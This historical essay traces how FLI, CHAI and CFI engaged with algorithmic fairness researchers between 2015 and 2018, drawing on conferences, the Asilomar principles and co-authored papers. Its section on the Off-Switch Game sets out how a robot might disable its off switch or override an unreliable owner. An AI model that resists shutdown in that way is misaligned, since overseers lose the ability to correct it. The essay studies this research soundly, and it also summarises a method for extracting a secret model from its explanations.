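FLI designed the first conference for "the world's leading AI builders", who would talk to each other and to experts in economics, law and ethics. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 11 members of the scientific organising committee. Nine came from AI research or companies, including the three founders of DeepMind, and the other two were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The committee included no lawyer or ethicist, although law and ethics was one of the conference's main themes. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the money and the organisational support.

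Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave a talk on AI and the law, one of the four that opened the conference. According to his biography in the Future of Life Institute's list, he worked mainly on robotics and the internet, and had written about drones, driverless cars and privacy. His work on privacy was close to that of the fairness scholars, but his biography doesn't mention discrimination.

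David Vladeck, of Georgetown University, spoke on the last morning. He had been head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, for nearly four years. There he supervised more than 430 lawyers, investigators and other staff who worked to protect consumers from unfair, deceptive or fraudulent practices. Joan Pettifer, the invented scholar who found that a lender's program was turning down women, would have had plenty to discuss with him. For instance, if the lender had told its customers that the program treated everyone alike, he might have called that deceptive.

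A third guest, Howie Lempel, had worked in the kind of place where risk scores matter most. He had clerked at the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) prison project and at the public defenders' office in New Orleans, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. At the time of the conference, he was on leave from law school and investigating global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy. Machine learning scarcely features in his biography, so he doesn't count as a fairness scholar. But he would have known from experience what a bail hearing was like when *Machine Bias* came out sixteen months after the Puerto Rico conference.

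Vladeck's session covered liability, military systems and financial systems, and one of its questions was "who should be held liable if things go wrong?" Accountability was therefore on the programme, though nobody there named it as a research subject. FLI's main example, as in its research priorities, was lawsuits over deaths caused by self-driving cars.

An example like this draws attention away from discrimination, so lawyers who start from accidents could discuss liability without considering it. When a car crashes, everybody can see that something has gone wrong, and a court only has to decide who pays. When Pettifer's lender turns down a woman, she sees only one refusal, which might be reasonable. The harm becomes visible only when somebody compares her record with those of hundreds of men, and the lender holds those records.

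Price, Bostrom, Shanahan and Russell, four of the five academics who would later lead CFI or be prominent in it, were in Puerto Rico. The fifth, Zoubin Ghahramani, was not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who would announce CFI eleven months later, and Adrian Weller, who would become one of its fellows, also attended. Their shared attendance may help to explain why Ó hÉigeartaigh could refer to a "Puerto Rico Agenda" without defining it. The people who were about to plan a new centre therefore spent three days with two law professors, four economists and no fairness scholars.

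### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI invited a wider range of people to the second conference. The number from philosophy, psychology and the social sciences rose from four to 13, and five came from governments, the United Nations and campaign groups, which had sent nobody to Puerto Rico. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists seven members of the organising committee, all of whom had served on the committee for Puerto Rico. So the same group, or FLI's staff working with it, must have decided to broaden the invitations.

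Crawford's biography comes closest in either list to describing work on fairness and accountability. She was a researcher at Microsoft in New York, and her subjects included "data discrimination", "algorithmic accountability" and the use of predictions in legal decisions. Her biography also mentions the AI Now symposium. Whittaker's biography, which does not mention the symposium, describes her work on measuring the internet's performance and her advice to the White House and others on AI, data ethics and privacy.

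Nobody has explained publicly how Crawford came to be on the guest list, but the biographies show that she shared affiliations with two members of the organising committee, either of whom might have recommended her. She and Francesca Rossi both belonged to the World Economic Forum's council on AI and robotics, and she and Eric Horvitz both worked at Microsoft. If either did recommend her, she reached FLI through professional contacts in mainstream AI rather than through the AI safety organisations.

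Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, who started the FAT/ML workshops, are not on FLI's attendee list. Neither are danah boyd of Data & Society and Latanya Sweeney, the Harvard professor who studied discriminatory advertisements. Any of them could have declined an invitation. Judging by the list alone, FLI had made contact with AI Now but not with FAT/ML.

#### Who spoke, and about what

Crawford, one of the leading fairness scholars, spoke on the final morning, 8 January, on a panel called "AI & Law". The other panellists were Calo, Walker of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Matt Scherer, an employment lawyer who wrote about AI regulation. FLI's question for the whole session was how to update "legal systems, international treaties and algorithms to be more fair, ethical and efficient". The organisers had not applied the word "fair" to algorithms in their programme for Puerto Rico, and its use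 here brought the fairness scholars' subject into the main programme.

Calo gave a keynote on the opening morning, when five speakers reviewed progress since Puerto Rico, and then joined Crawford's panel. Whittaker appears in the group photograph but not among the speakers or panellists.

Anthony Romero, the executive director of the ACLU, was on a panel about policy and governance in the same session as Crawford's. He had led a lawsuit against an Arizona law that invited the police to racially profile people, and the ACLU was campaigning to halve the number of Americans in prison. He was not a researcher, and his biography doesn't mention algorithms, but few people at Asilomar could have had more reason to care whether a program like COMPAS was unfair to Black defendants. His panel also included the head of Human Rights Watch's arms division, a United Nations adviser on crime and justice,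 and the director of IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. Because the panelists worked on such different subjects, they may have discussed discrimination for only a few minutes.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, praised FLI for its mix of guests. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he named Romero and the economist Jeffrey Sachs among his favourite speakers and described them as people "not traditionally involved in this AI conversation". His remark also suggests that in 2017 the head of America's best-known civil liberties organisation still seemed an unusual guest at a conference about the benefits of AI.

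The organisers added Crawford and Romero to the speakers on law, but gave law, policy and ethics about the same amount of time as before. Both conferences had five main sessions of three hours each. The first was a general review, two were about human-level AI and what might follow it, one was about economics, and the one on the last morning was about law and ethics.

#### The workshop before the conference

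Fairness scholars probably missed the sessions that were technically closest to their own work. On 4 and 5 January, before the conference, FLI held a workshop for the researchers it had funded. On the first morning, Russell, Rossi, Weller, Owain Evans and Vincent Conitzer gave talks on value learning, or how a machine can find out what people want, and then discussed future research. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Evans presented work that included inverse reinforcement learning from people who are ignorant or inconsistent, such as a driver who stays off a toll road because she missed the turning.

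Derek, who won't pay the toll because he has less money than his neighbour, would have been a relevant example in the talks on 4 January about whose preferences a machine should learn. Crawford and Whittaker had no FLI grant, and registration for the main conference opened the following afternoon, so they missed the discussion unless they came early. On 8 January, Crawford joined a panel made up mostly of lawyers, which discussed law.

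Asaro had a better opportunity because, as a grantee, he presented his liability research on 5 January, in a session on governance and ethics with Bostrom, Wendell Wallach, Heather Roff and Moshe Vardi. He also appears in the photograph from the main conference. By then FLI had taken two of the steps of engagement with him.

#### What being there could lead to

An attendance list shows only who was present. If a guest at Asilomar had dinner with seven people chosen at random from the 148 others on the list, the chance of sitting with Crawford or Whittaker would be about 9%. Over three such dinners, it would rise to about 25%, so about three-quarters of the guests would have eaten with neither of them. In practice, people at conferences look for friends to sit with, and the AI safety researchers had many friends there.

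Guests at the main conference could meet strangers at meals, at a banquet and in two hours of breakout sessions on each of the first two afternoons. Whittaker may have said more in one of these sessions than some panellists said on stage. Lin met several people he had known only online or by reputation. He said he was already contacting people about new projects, and he hoped funding would follow. If Crawford or Whittaker found collaborators this way, the results should appear in joint papers.

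The guests from CHAI and CFI also had a chance to meet the fairness scholars. CHAI's group included Andrew Critch and four of its founding investigators (Russell, Anca Dragan, Bart Selman and Michael Wellman). CFI's included Price, Bostrom, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Weller, Stephen Cave and Marta Halina. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reports that all three of CSER's founders spoke or sat on panels. Price's panel, on AI and ethics, was in the same session as Crawford's. But FLI issued the invitations, so even a conversation there between Crawford and Cave would not show that CFI had sought her out. Neither guest list shows whom CFI and CHAI invited to their own meetings.

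### How the guests chose 23 principles

The main product of Asilomar was a list of 23 principles for AI, and everyone at the conference had a chance to influence it. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers arrived at the list:

1. Before the conference, they read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and collected the opinions they found about how to manage it.
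2. They reduced this collection to a set of draft principles by looking for places where the opinions overlapped.
3. They sent a survey to the people who were coming, who suggested changes and additions, and they revised the draft substantially.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They improved some principles, added others, and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
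5. The organisers surveyed all the guests on every version and kept only principles that at least 90% supported.

The last step made it much easier to block a principle than to add one. If all 149 people on the list had answered the survey, it would have taken 15 objections to block a principle. The AI safety organisations had 33 people there and industry had 45, so either group could have blocked one alone. Crawford, Whittaker, Asaro, Calo and Romero could not have done so by themselves, and they would have needed at least 130 other people to agree with them to add a principle.

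The rule also favoured general statements, because people who disagree about details can usually agree only on generalities. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) says the groups looked for basic principles "we could all agree on". Suppose Pettifer had been at Asilomar and had proposed that no program may wrongly refuse women more often than men. Many guests could have supported this, but 15 computer scientists who knew the recent proofs that standards of fairness can conflict could reasonably have objected. If she had proposed instead that AI should treat people fairly, hardly anyone would have objected, because a lender could interpret "fairly" in whatever way suited it.

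The final list therefore doesn't show whether anyone at Asilomar raised the subject of discrimination. Somebody may have proposed a principle about it that won 85% support and was left out. The organisers' account includes the principles that passed, but not the ones that failed or the number of people who voted.

### Transparency, privacy and bias in the principles

None of the 23 principles mentions bias, discrimination, race or sex. But several deal with transparency or privacy, and these are closer to FAT/ML's concerns than FLI's 2015 research priorities were. The next table shows how the closest ones apply to two cases, Pettifer's lender and a court that uses risk scores like COMPAS's.

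| Principle | What it asks for | What it would do in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Failure transparency | When an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why | Would help a woman whom the lender refused, if somebody first recognised the refusal as a harm |
| 8. Judicial transparency | An autonomous system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can check | Would let a judge examine the reasons for a defendant's score; does not apply to the lender |
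| 12. Personal privacy | People should be able to see, manage and control the data they generate | Would let a borrower or defendant see her own record but not compare it with other people's |
| 13. Liberty and privacy | The use of AI on personal data must not unreasonably restrict people's liberty | Might apply to bail and sentencing, depending on what counts as unreasonable |
| 14. Shared benefit | AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible | Could be met by a program that helped most borrowers and wrongly refused a minority |

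The principle on judicial transparency is the closest to the fairness scholars' work, because it is about courts, and ProPublica had published *Machine Bias* eight months earlier. An explanation would have given defendants something to use in an appeal. But a court could follow the principle and still treat groups unequally, because a judge could have a clear and accurate explanation for every score without noticing that the program wrongly flagged one group far more often than the other. She would find that out only by counting the errors in each group, which the principle doesn't require. It is also debatable whether a score that a judge is free to ignore comes from an "autonomous system".

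The word "fair" occurs in the second principle, on research funding, which calls for money to study, among other questions, how to update "our legal systems to be more fair and efficient". A resolution in the California legislature, reproduced on LegiScan, quotes the principle in full. The question for Crawford's session at the conference was almost the same, but it also included how to make algorithms more fair. That part was dropped from the principle, perhaps by an accident of editing, since the principle has a separate question about making AI systems robust. But a funder who followed the principle literally would fund research on fairer courts, and not necessarily on the fairness of the software they use.

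Lin signed the principles but criticized the one on shared benefit. He thought it relied on consequentialism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall results, which could permit severe harm to a small group if everyone else gained enough. He preferred to leave room for rights and duties, which protect people regardless of the overall result. He made a similar criticism of the first principle, under which AI research should aim at "beneficial intelligence". He told Conn that an action can rarely benefit everyone and usually goes against some groups' interests.

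Lin's argument is very close to the fairness scholars' objection to the scores in Broward County. A program that predicts reoffending quite well may make a county safer on the whole, but it harms the people it wrongly flags. If they are mostly Black, the benefit to the majority does not resolve their complaint. Lin didn't mention race or risk scores, but his argument explains why a principle of the most benefit for the most people can't replace one about discrimination.

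He raised the same difficulty about value alignment, saying that people have many different values, some of them bad, so a machine that matches whatever values its owner chooses is only a good start. For example, a program could be perfectly aligned with a lender who prefers not to lend to women.

### Who signed them

FLI invited anyone who agreed with the principles to sign them, including people who had not been at Asilomar. CSER counted more than 1,500 signatures by 31 January 2017. FLI later reported 3,542 signatories, including 1,200 AI or robotics researchers, and its *FLI Open Letters* now gives 5,720. CSER also said in its statement that its researchers and advisers helped to develop the principles and agree on them.

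Attending the conference did not commit anyone to signing the principles. Whether Crawford or Whittaker signed is unconfirmed, and the 90% rule doesn't settle the question, because both could have voted against every principle without changing the result. Either answer would be hard to interpret. If Crawford signed, she may only have thought the principles better than nothing, as Lin did. If she didn't, she may have objected to what they left out, or she may not sign such documents at all.

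FLI then interviewed 15 people about the principles. Its list of interviewees includes one lawyer, Kay Firth-Butterfield, but not Crawford, Whittaker, Calo or Romero. FLI may have asked those four and been refused. The related articles covered income inequality and privacy, among other subjects, so the discussion did include present-day problems.

Some of the people FLI did interview wanted more attention to such problems. Daniel Weld, whom FLI had funded to work on preventing harmful side effects, agreed with the principle that we should not assume an upper limit on AI's future abilities. But he told FLI that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He thought this distracted people from nearer problems that were likely to be bigger, and he was much more worried about the loss of jobs. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought the two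 concerns were connected. He argued that fewer people would misuse AI or handle it irresponsibly in a more equal society, so sharing its benefits was "very central to the safety question".

Neither of them mentioned software that treats groups differently. Lin did, while explaining to Conn why engineers can't leave ethics to other people. He said that some health apps from Silicon Valley had no way to record a woman's periods because the men who programmed them had not thought of it. He suggested that no one had set out to discriminate, but that the apps still ignored part of the health of half the population.

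## What they published, and with which fairness scholars

Joint research is the highest of the four steps of engagement. Adrian Weller of CFI had reached it by July 2017, when he published a new definition of fairness with four researchers on discrimination. Anca Dragan, a founding investigator of CHAI, published two papers with Moritz Hardt, the co-founder of FAT/ML, in the summer of 2018. FLI wrote little research of its own, and its name appears mainly in funding acknowledgements.

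### CFI's project on fair machine learning

When CFI opened in October 2016, Cambridge promised a project on making algorithms transparent. Price later wrote in the newsletter of the European Philosophy of Science Association that CFI had ten projects, each with an academic leader and most with at least one postdoctoral researcher. One aim of the more technical projects was to make machine learning systems "fair, trustworthy, and interpretable". He listed this alongside aligning AI with human values, so CFI could accommodate both fairness and alignment researchers.

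Price's article has no date, and he doesn't name any project leaders. He wrote it after the launch, perhaps in 2017 or perhaps several years later. Weller probably led the work on fairness, since his publications fit it better than those of anyone else known to have been at the centre.

Price also said he wanted systems to be fair, trustworthy and interpretable "in the sense that their decisions are understandable". That defines "interpretable" but not "fair", since Joan Pettifer's lender could explain every refusal clearly and still refuse too many women. Weller's papers are much better evidence of what CFI's people did about discrimination.

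### Fairness as preference

Weller became a fairness scholar in 2017 with his first paper on the subject, *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, written with Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Isabel Valera, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and Krishna Gummadi. His four co-authors were fairness scholars who had already written two papers together that year on preventing discrimination by classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "lend" and "refuse".

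Most definitions of fairness at the time required some kind of equality. Treatment parity requires a program to ignore a person's sex or race, and impact parity requires it to give the good outcome to the same share of each group. Both can make a program's decisions less accurate. Impact parity can also make one group worse off without helping the other, if the program can reach it only by taking good outcomes away from the first group.

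Zafar and colleagues borrowed a different idea from the economics of dividing goods, where a division is "envy-free" if nobody would rather have somebody else's share. They let a program use a different rule for each group. The program offers "preferred treatment" if each group does at least as well under its own rule as under any other group's, and "preferred impact" if each group does at least as well as it would under impact parity.

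Let B(g, r) be the share of group g that gets the good outcome under rule r. Preferred treatment requires B(women, women's rule) ≥ B(women, men's rule) and B(men, men's rule) ≥ B(men, women's rule). Preferred impact requires B(women, women's rule) ≥ B(women, parity rule), and likewise for men.

Suppose Pettifer's lender has 100 applicants of each sex and can choose among three rules:

| Rule | Women who would get a loan | Men who would get a loan |
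|---|---|---|
| Women's rule | 55 | 50 |
| Men's rule | 40 | 60 |
| One rule with impact parity | 45 | 45 |

If the lender applies each group's own rule, 55 women and 60 men get loans. Neither group would want to swap rules, and both do better than under parity. The lender therefore meets both conditions, although it lends to five more men than women.

Pettifer might not be satisfied with this, and the authors' own test on 20,000 artificial cases in two groups shows how much inequality preferred treatment can allow. The program classified 87% of cases correctly without any fairness requirement, and only 57% with both kinds of parity. Preferred treatment kept the accuracy at 87% but gave the good outcome to 20% of one group and 84% of the other. It still met the condition, because only 17% of the worse-off group would have got the good outcome under the other group's rule. Preferred impact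 was a compromise that classified 76% of cases correctly and gave both groups more good outcomes than parity did.

The authors then used three real datasets: ProPublica's COMPAS records, a standard income dataset, and New York police records of people officers had stopped and questioned. In all three, preferred treatment was about as accurate as having no fairness requirement, and preferred impact was more accurate than parity. Requiring both at once reduced accuracy more, and on the income data it was slightly less accurate than parity.

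On the police records, the program without a fairness requirement treated Black pedestrians better than white ones, because a larger share of the white people the police had stopped were carrying an illegal weapon. The police could still have been unfair. If officers needed less reason to stop a Black pedestrian, more of the Black people they stopped would have been innocent, and a program trained on their records would learn this pattern.

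There are two serious objections to the definition. The first is that separate rules for men and women break treatment parity, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are often illegal for that reason. The second is that a group's members may not share its preference. A woman with an excellent record might get a loan only under the men's rule, even if women as a whole do better under their own. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) calls the group version "fundamentally different" from envy-freeness, despite the resemblance. Zafar and colleagues left individual preferences for later research and accepted that equality is sometimes the right goal.

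### Which questions people think COMPAS should ask

In September and October 2017, Weller and Gummadi worked with Nina Grgić-Hlača and Elissa Redmiles to survey 576 Americans about COMPAS, asking whether a court should use various kinds of information to decide on bail. COMPAS draws on a long questionnaire that asks defendants, for example, about their high school grades and whether a hungry person has a right to steal.

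Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues published the results in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018). They recruited 196 of the respondents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Of these, 95% thought it fair to use the current charge and 94% the defendant's own criminal record. But 71% thought it unfair to use education and behaviour at school, and 67% the criminal records of family and friends. The question about the hungry person concerned attitudes to crime, which 51% thought it unfair to use and 40% thought it fair to use.

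To find out why people disagreed, the authors also asked respondents to rate each kind of information on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, whether it was private, whether people could choose it and whether it caused defendants to break the terms of their bail. A simple statistical model using only these ratings correctly predicted about 88% of respondents' judgments of fairness. This suggests that people weighed the properties in similar ways but disagreed about the facts, above all about what causes what. The two properties about discrimination did not significantly improve the predictions, and the authors concluded that people have many objections to such programs besides discrimination.

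The survey can't establish whether the ratings or the verdict on fairness came first. Somebody who felt it was unfair to ask about school might have called school irrelevant to justify the feeling. A separate survey without the fairness question produced similar ratings overall, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The respondents were also members of the public, not defendants. A man who had grown up among people with criminal records might have had stronger views on whether a court should ask about his friends.

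This research was also relevant to value alignment. Russell had said that a robot would have to cope with people whose values varied widely. If some of that variation is really disagreement about facts, a robot could resolve part of it with better evidence, without deciding whose values to follow.

*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, a study of public attitudes from November 2018, cites the COMPAS survey and another paper that Weller wrote with Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and Gummadi. The second paper is about choosing the information that a fair program should use.

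### The off-switch game

CHAI began with a problem further from courts and lenders. Three months after it opened, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot doesn't need a survival instinct to resist. If its goal is to fetch the coffee, it has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once somebody has switched it off.

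In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to its owner. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot is considering throwing out the papers on her desk. It believes there is a 70% chance that this would help her, which is worth 10, and a 30% chance that it would harm her, which is worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0.

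| The robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Wait, if she never makes a mistake | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Wait, if she is wrong 10% of the time | 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 | 6 |
| Wait, if she is wrong 40% of the time | 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 | 3 |

If the owner never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 3 more than acting, because she stops the robot exactly when the papers matter. The robot leaves the switch alone because she knows something that it doesn't. If it were certain that the papers were rubbish, it would learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would be worse than acting if she might press the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is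 unsure whether the action would help or harm. They concluded that designers should make machines uncertain about what people want.

The result depends on how reliable the human is. In the example, the robot does better to ignore its owner once she is wrong more than 30% of the time. The authors thought this was sometimes right, since a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car shouldn't be able to switch it off. A robot can also be too uncertain, because one that has no idea what its owner wants can't suggest anything useful.

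A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extended the results to any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes. It grew out of a workshop in MIRIx, a programme connected with MIRI, so at least some of the early interest in the game came from the older AI safety network.

"The Off-Switch Game" includes only one human. It suggests that she could stand for the whole human race, and mentions a second human only as a complication for later work. It therefore doesn't cover Ruth and Derek, the neighbours who make different choices at the toll road. A robot serving them both might believe that Ruth is wrong 10% of the time and Derek 40%. By the figures in the table, it would let Ruth stop it, since 6 is more than 4, but would disable the switch when Derek was in charge, since 3 is less than 4.

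The robot might also misjudge how often Derek makes mistakes, since some of his choices could look irrational only because he has less money. A fairness scholar would probably have asked who estimates the error rates and from whose behaviour. The paper does not discuss this question, although its result depends on the answer.

### Milli, Dragan and Hardt

Smitha Milli's papers connect CHAI's early research to FAT/ML. In May 2017, according to Timelines, she published a paper with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell on whether robots should be obedient. The following summer, she and Dragan published two papers with Hardt, who by then also worked at Berkeley.

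#### How an explanation can give away a program

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that a company's wish to keep its program secret can conflict with the wish of the people it judges to know how it reached its decisions. They studied a common kind of explanation, the gradient, which shows how much the program's output would change if each input changed slightly.

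Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for every £1,000 of income and subtracts 30 for every missed payment. An explanation of this kind would give any applicant the numbers 2 and −30, which are the lender's whole method, and anyone could then copy it. A single explanation is enough to copy any program that multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results.

Small neural networks are harder to copy. The network in the paper is a patchwork of such simple programs, each applying to some of the possible inputs. The copier picks a line through the space of inputs and searches along it for points where the explanation suddenly changes. Each change reveals the weights of one unit. For a network with h units, the copier needs a number of explanations roughly in proportion to h log h, however many inputs the network takes. If the copier had only the program's answers, the number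 needed would also grow with the number of inputs.

The authors tested a more practical method on image recognition. A copy of one network that reads handwritten digits needed 10 explanations to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary answers. The advantage fell to about tenfold for two larger networks that classify photographs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on privacy, lists the method among the ways of extracting a secret program from its explanations.

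This research on transparency bears on accountability, because a company could cite it as a reason for refusing to explain a score to a defendant. But the authors were concerned with the company losing its secret, and did not ask whom the program had harmed or who should answer for it. So although a fairness scholar co-wrote the paper, it is not about fairness.

#### What it costs to please a program

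The other paper, *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018), is plainly about fairness. People who know how a program scores them will try to raise their scores. Some Americans, for instance, open extra credit accounts to improve their credit scores. Lenders can respond by requiring a higher score, and Milli and colleagues worked out how this affects borrowers who would have repaid anyway. They defined the "social burden" of a rule as the average cost that people who deserve a good decision must bear to get one.

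Suppose Ruth and Derek would both repay a loan. Her score is 55 and his is 45, and each extra point costs £10. If the lender requires 50 points, Ruth pays nothing and Derek pays £50, so the average burden is £25. The lender then finds that unreliable borrowers are buying points too, and raises the requirement to 60. Now Ruth must pay £50 and Derek £150. The average burden rises to £100, and the gap between them doubles from £50 to £100.

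The gap would be even wider if each point cost Derek more. At £20 a point, he would pay £300 to get the loan, while Ruth would pay £50. The authors gave several reasons why costs might differ between groups. For example, students from poor families often know less about how to apply to selective colleges, so they find it harder to present themselves in the way a college wants.

Milli and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. Under their assumptions, a lender that wants to be more accurate has to raise its ordinary requirement, and this always increases the burden. The gap between groups also grows if the deserving members of one group tend to have lower scores, or if the groups have the same scores but one finds it harder to raise them. The researchers argued that institutions should set a requirement somewhere between the ordinary one and the most accurate one, depending on the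 case, rather than ignore cheating. A charity sending aid after an earthquake, for example, has good reason not to make victims prove too much.

They illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the required score would burden the Black borrowers more. The data did not include what people spend on raising their scores, so the authors assumed a fixed cost per point. Their example is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The authors also assumed that people respond to a rule in the best possible way, which they admitted was unlikely.

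The paper opens with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. It is about people exploiting the measures that machines use. The subject suited people from CHAI because AI safety researchers worried about machines exploiting bad measures, as FLI's robot vacuum cleaner did when it emptied its dirt onto the floor to clean it up again.

Even so, the paper draws more on Hardt's earlier work than on CHAI's. He published a model of the same problem in 2016, and *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes that model as the one most later researchers adopted. The article lists the paper with Milli and Dragan among several on the social effects of such programs, and also cites a 2021 paper by Zhang and Conitzer. If this is Vincent Conitzer, whose research on moral machines FLI funded in 2015, then an FLI grantee later worked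 on Hardt's problem too.

### Whether the institutions can claim these papers

| Paper | First version | People from CFI or CHAI | Fairness scholars | Credit to the institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | November 2016 | Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | None | Thanks CHAI, Open Philanthropy and FLI |
| Zafar and colleagues | July 2017 | Weller | Zafar, Valera, Gomez Rodriguez, Gummadi | Weller thanks the Leverhulme Trust "via the CFI" |
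| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | February 2018 | Weller | Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi | Weller thanks the Leverhulme Trust "via the CFI" |
| Milli and colleagues, on explanations | July 2018 | Dragan | Hardt | None |
| Milli and colleagues, on social burden | August 2018 | Dragan | Hardt | None |

CFI has the stronger claim. Weller thanked it in both papers, and the first came out within the period. But he listed his affiliations as Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, and he also thanked the Turing Institute for funding. CFI may have paid for only a small part of his time. He might have written the same papers without it, since his co-authors were not at Cambridge and nothing suggests that CFI introduced them to him.

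Weller's paper is also relevant to the third step, a formal role. CFI had not recruited Weller, one of its fellows, from research on discrimination, but by July 2017 he was publishing on the subject. A fairness scholar who visited Cambridge that autumn would have found at least one colleague at CFI who knew her field well.

CHAI's claim is weaker, because neither of the papers with Hardt mentions it, and the one on social burden credits only the National Science Foundation. Dragan and her colleagues had thanked CHAI in the off-switch paper, so she would probably have done so again if the centre had paid for the work. She and Hardt taught at the same university and could easily have met without CHAI. The two papers show that one of CHAI's leading investigators worked with a founder of FAT/ML, but not that the centre arranged or funded their work.

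They also came out after 2017, although papers appear some time after the contact that leads to them. Weller and his colleagues, for example, collected their survey answers in September and October 2017 and published the paper the following February. If Milli, Dragan and Hardt took about as long, they did most of the work in the first half of 2018, but they could have started talking about it in 2017.

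FLI played a small part in this work. It helped pay for the off-switch game, which had no fairness scholar among its authors. Weller held one of its 2015 grants but did not thank FLI in either of his papers on fairness, so the money probably went to the project he had proposed, about machines that police other machines. Otherwise FLI mostly explained other people's research to the public. For example, it interviewed Patrick Lin, who talked about health apps that ignored women. An interview like this can bring a subject to new readers, but it is far from joint research.

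### Co-authorship since 2020

A handful of papers can't show how often people in the two fields worked together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure this for a later period. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS (the new name for NIPS) and FAccT. They searched for 114 terms from AI safety and 102 from AI ethics, the broader field that includes most fairness research, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Only 609 of the papers, or 9.5%, used terms from both lists.

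Roytburg and Miller then drew a network in which a link joins two people who have written a paper together. They excluded anyone with only one paper, leaving 4,564 people. Of the links, 83.1% stayed within one field. The figures for each field alone are lower, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a link between the fields counts against both. Of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. If people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, about 50 would have joined one of each.

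That is a large gap, but the method may exaggerate it. Just over half of the 4,564 people had a mixed record, with terms from both fields in their papers. The three percentages fit together exactly if nobody in the network had a mixed record, so the headline figure probably either excludes these people or assigns each of them to one side. Weller, who received AI safety funding and wrote about discrimination, would almost certainly have had a mixed record, and people like him are the most likely to connect the two fields.

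Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller assigned people to the two fields at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people in AI research writing with a great many others, whatever their field. A better sign of separation is the share of cross-field pairs of researchers within five links of each other, which was 16.9%, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

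In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers by topic, based on their titles and abstracts. The papers came from ten conferences and dated from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race, and it was not the main subject of any. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

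Their definitions partly explain this. Each paper could have only one main category. Ethics included discrimination and safety covered risks from highly capable systems, so a paper mainly about racial bias would have gone under ethics even if its authors worked at CHAI. But a safety paper could still mention race in passing, and very few did.

Neither study can settle what happened between 2014 and 2017. AI safety accounted for 0.5% of the 2020 papers that Silva and Oduro counted, or about 35, and 6.4% of the 2025 papers, or about 1,290. Those 1,290 are well over half of all the safety papers in their sample. Most of the safety researchers in the sample probably entered the field long after the Asilomar conference, so their choice of colleagues is poor evidence of what Russell's or Price's colleagues did in 2016. The field may have been more open when it was small, because researchers had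 fewer potential co-authors within it, or more closed, because so many of its members already knew each other.

The conferences also leave out some kinds of contact. Roytburg and Miller give a 2025 article on regulation as an example of research on accountability, and two of its three authors are Russell and CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg. The article is not in Roytburg and Miller's network because it came out in a policy journal. The papers that Weller and Dragan wrote with fairness scholars in 2017 and 2018 are not in it either, because they appeared too early.

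## What participants, critics and later researchers say

In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in print that fear of superintelligent machines was distracting people from the harm existing software was doing. They did not name FLI, CHAI or CFI, though Crawford probably had FLI partly in mind. The founders had already explained why long-term risk needed its own institutions, so most of their statements are relevant to the criticism but were not made in reply to it. Later researchers have mostly studied AI safety as a whole, and their findings fit FLI better than the two university centres.

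### Crawford's essay of June 2016

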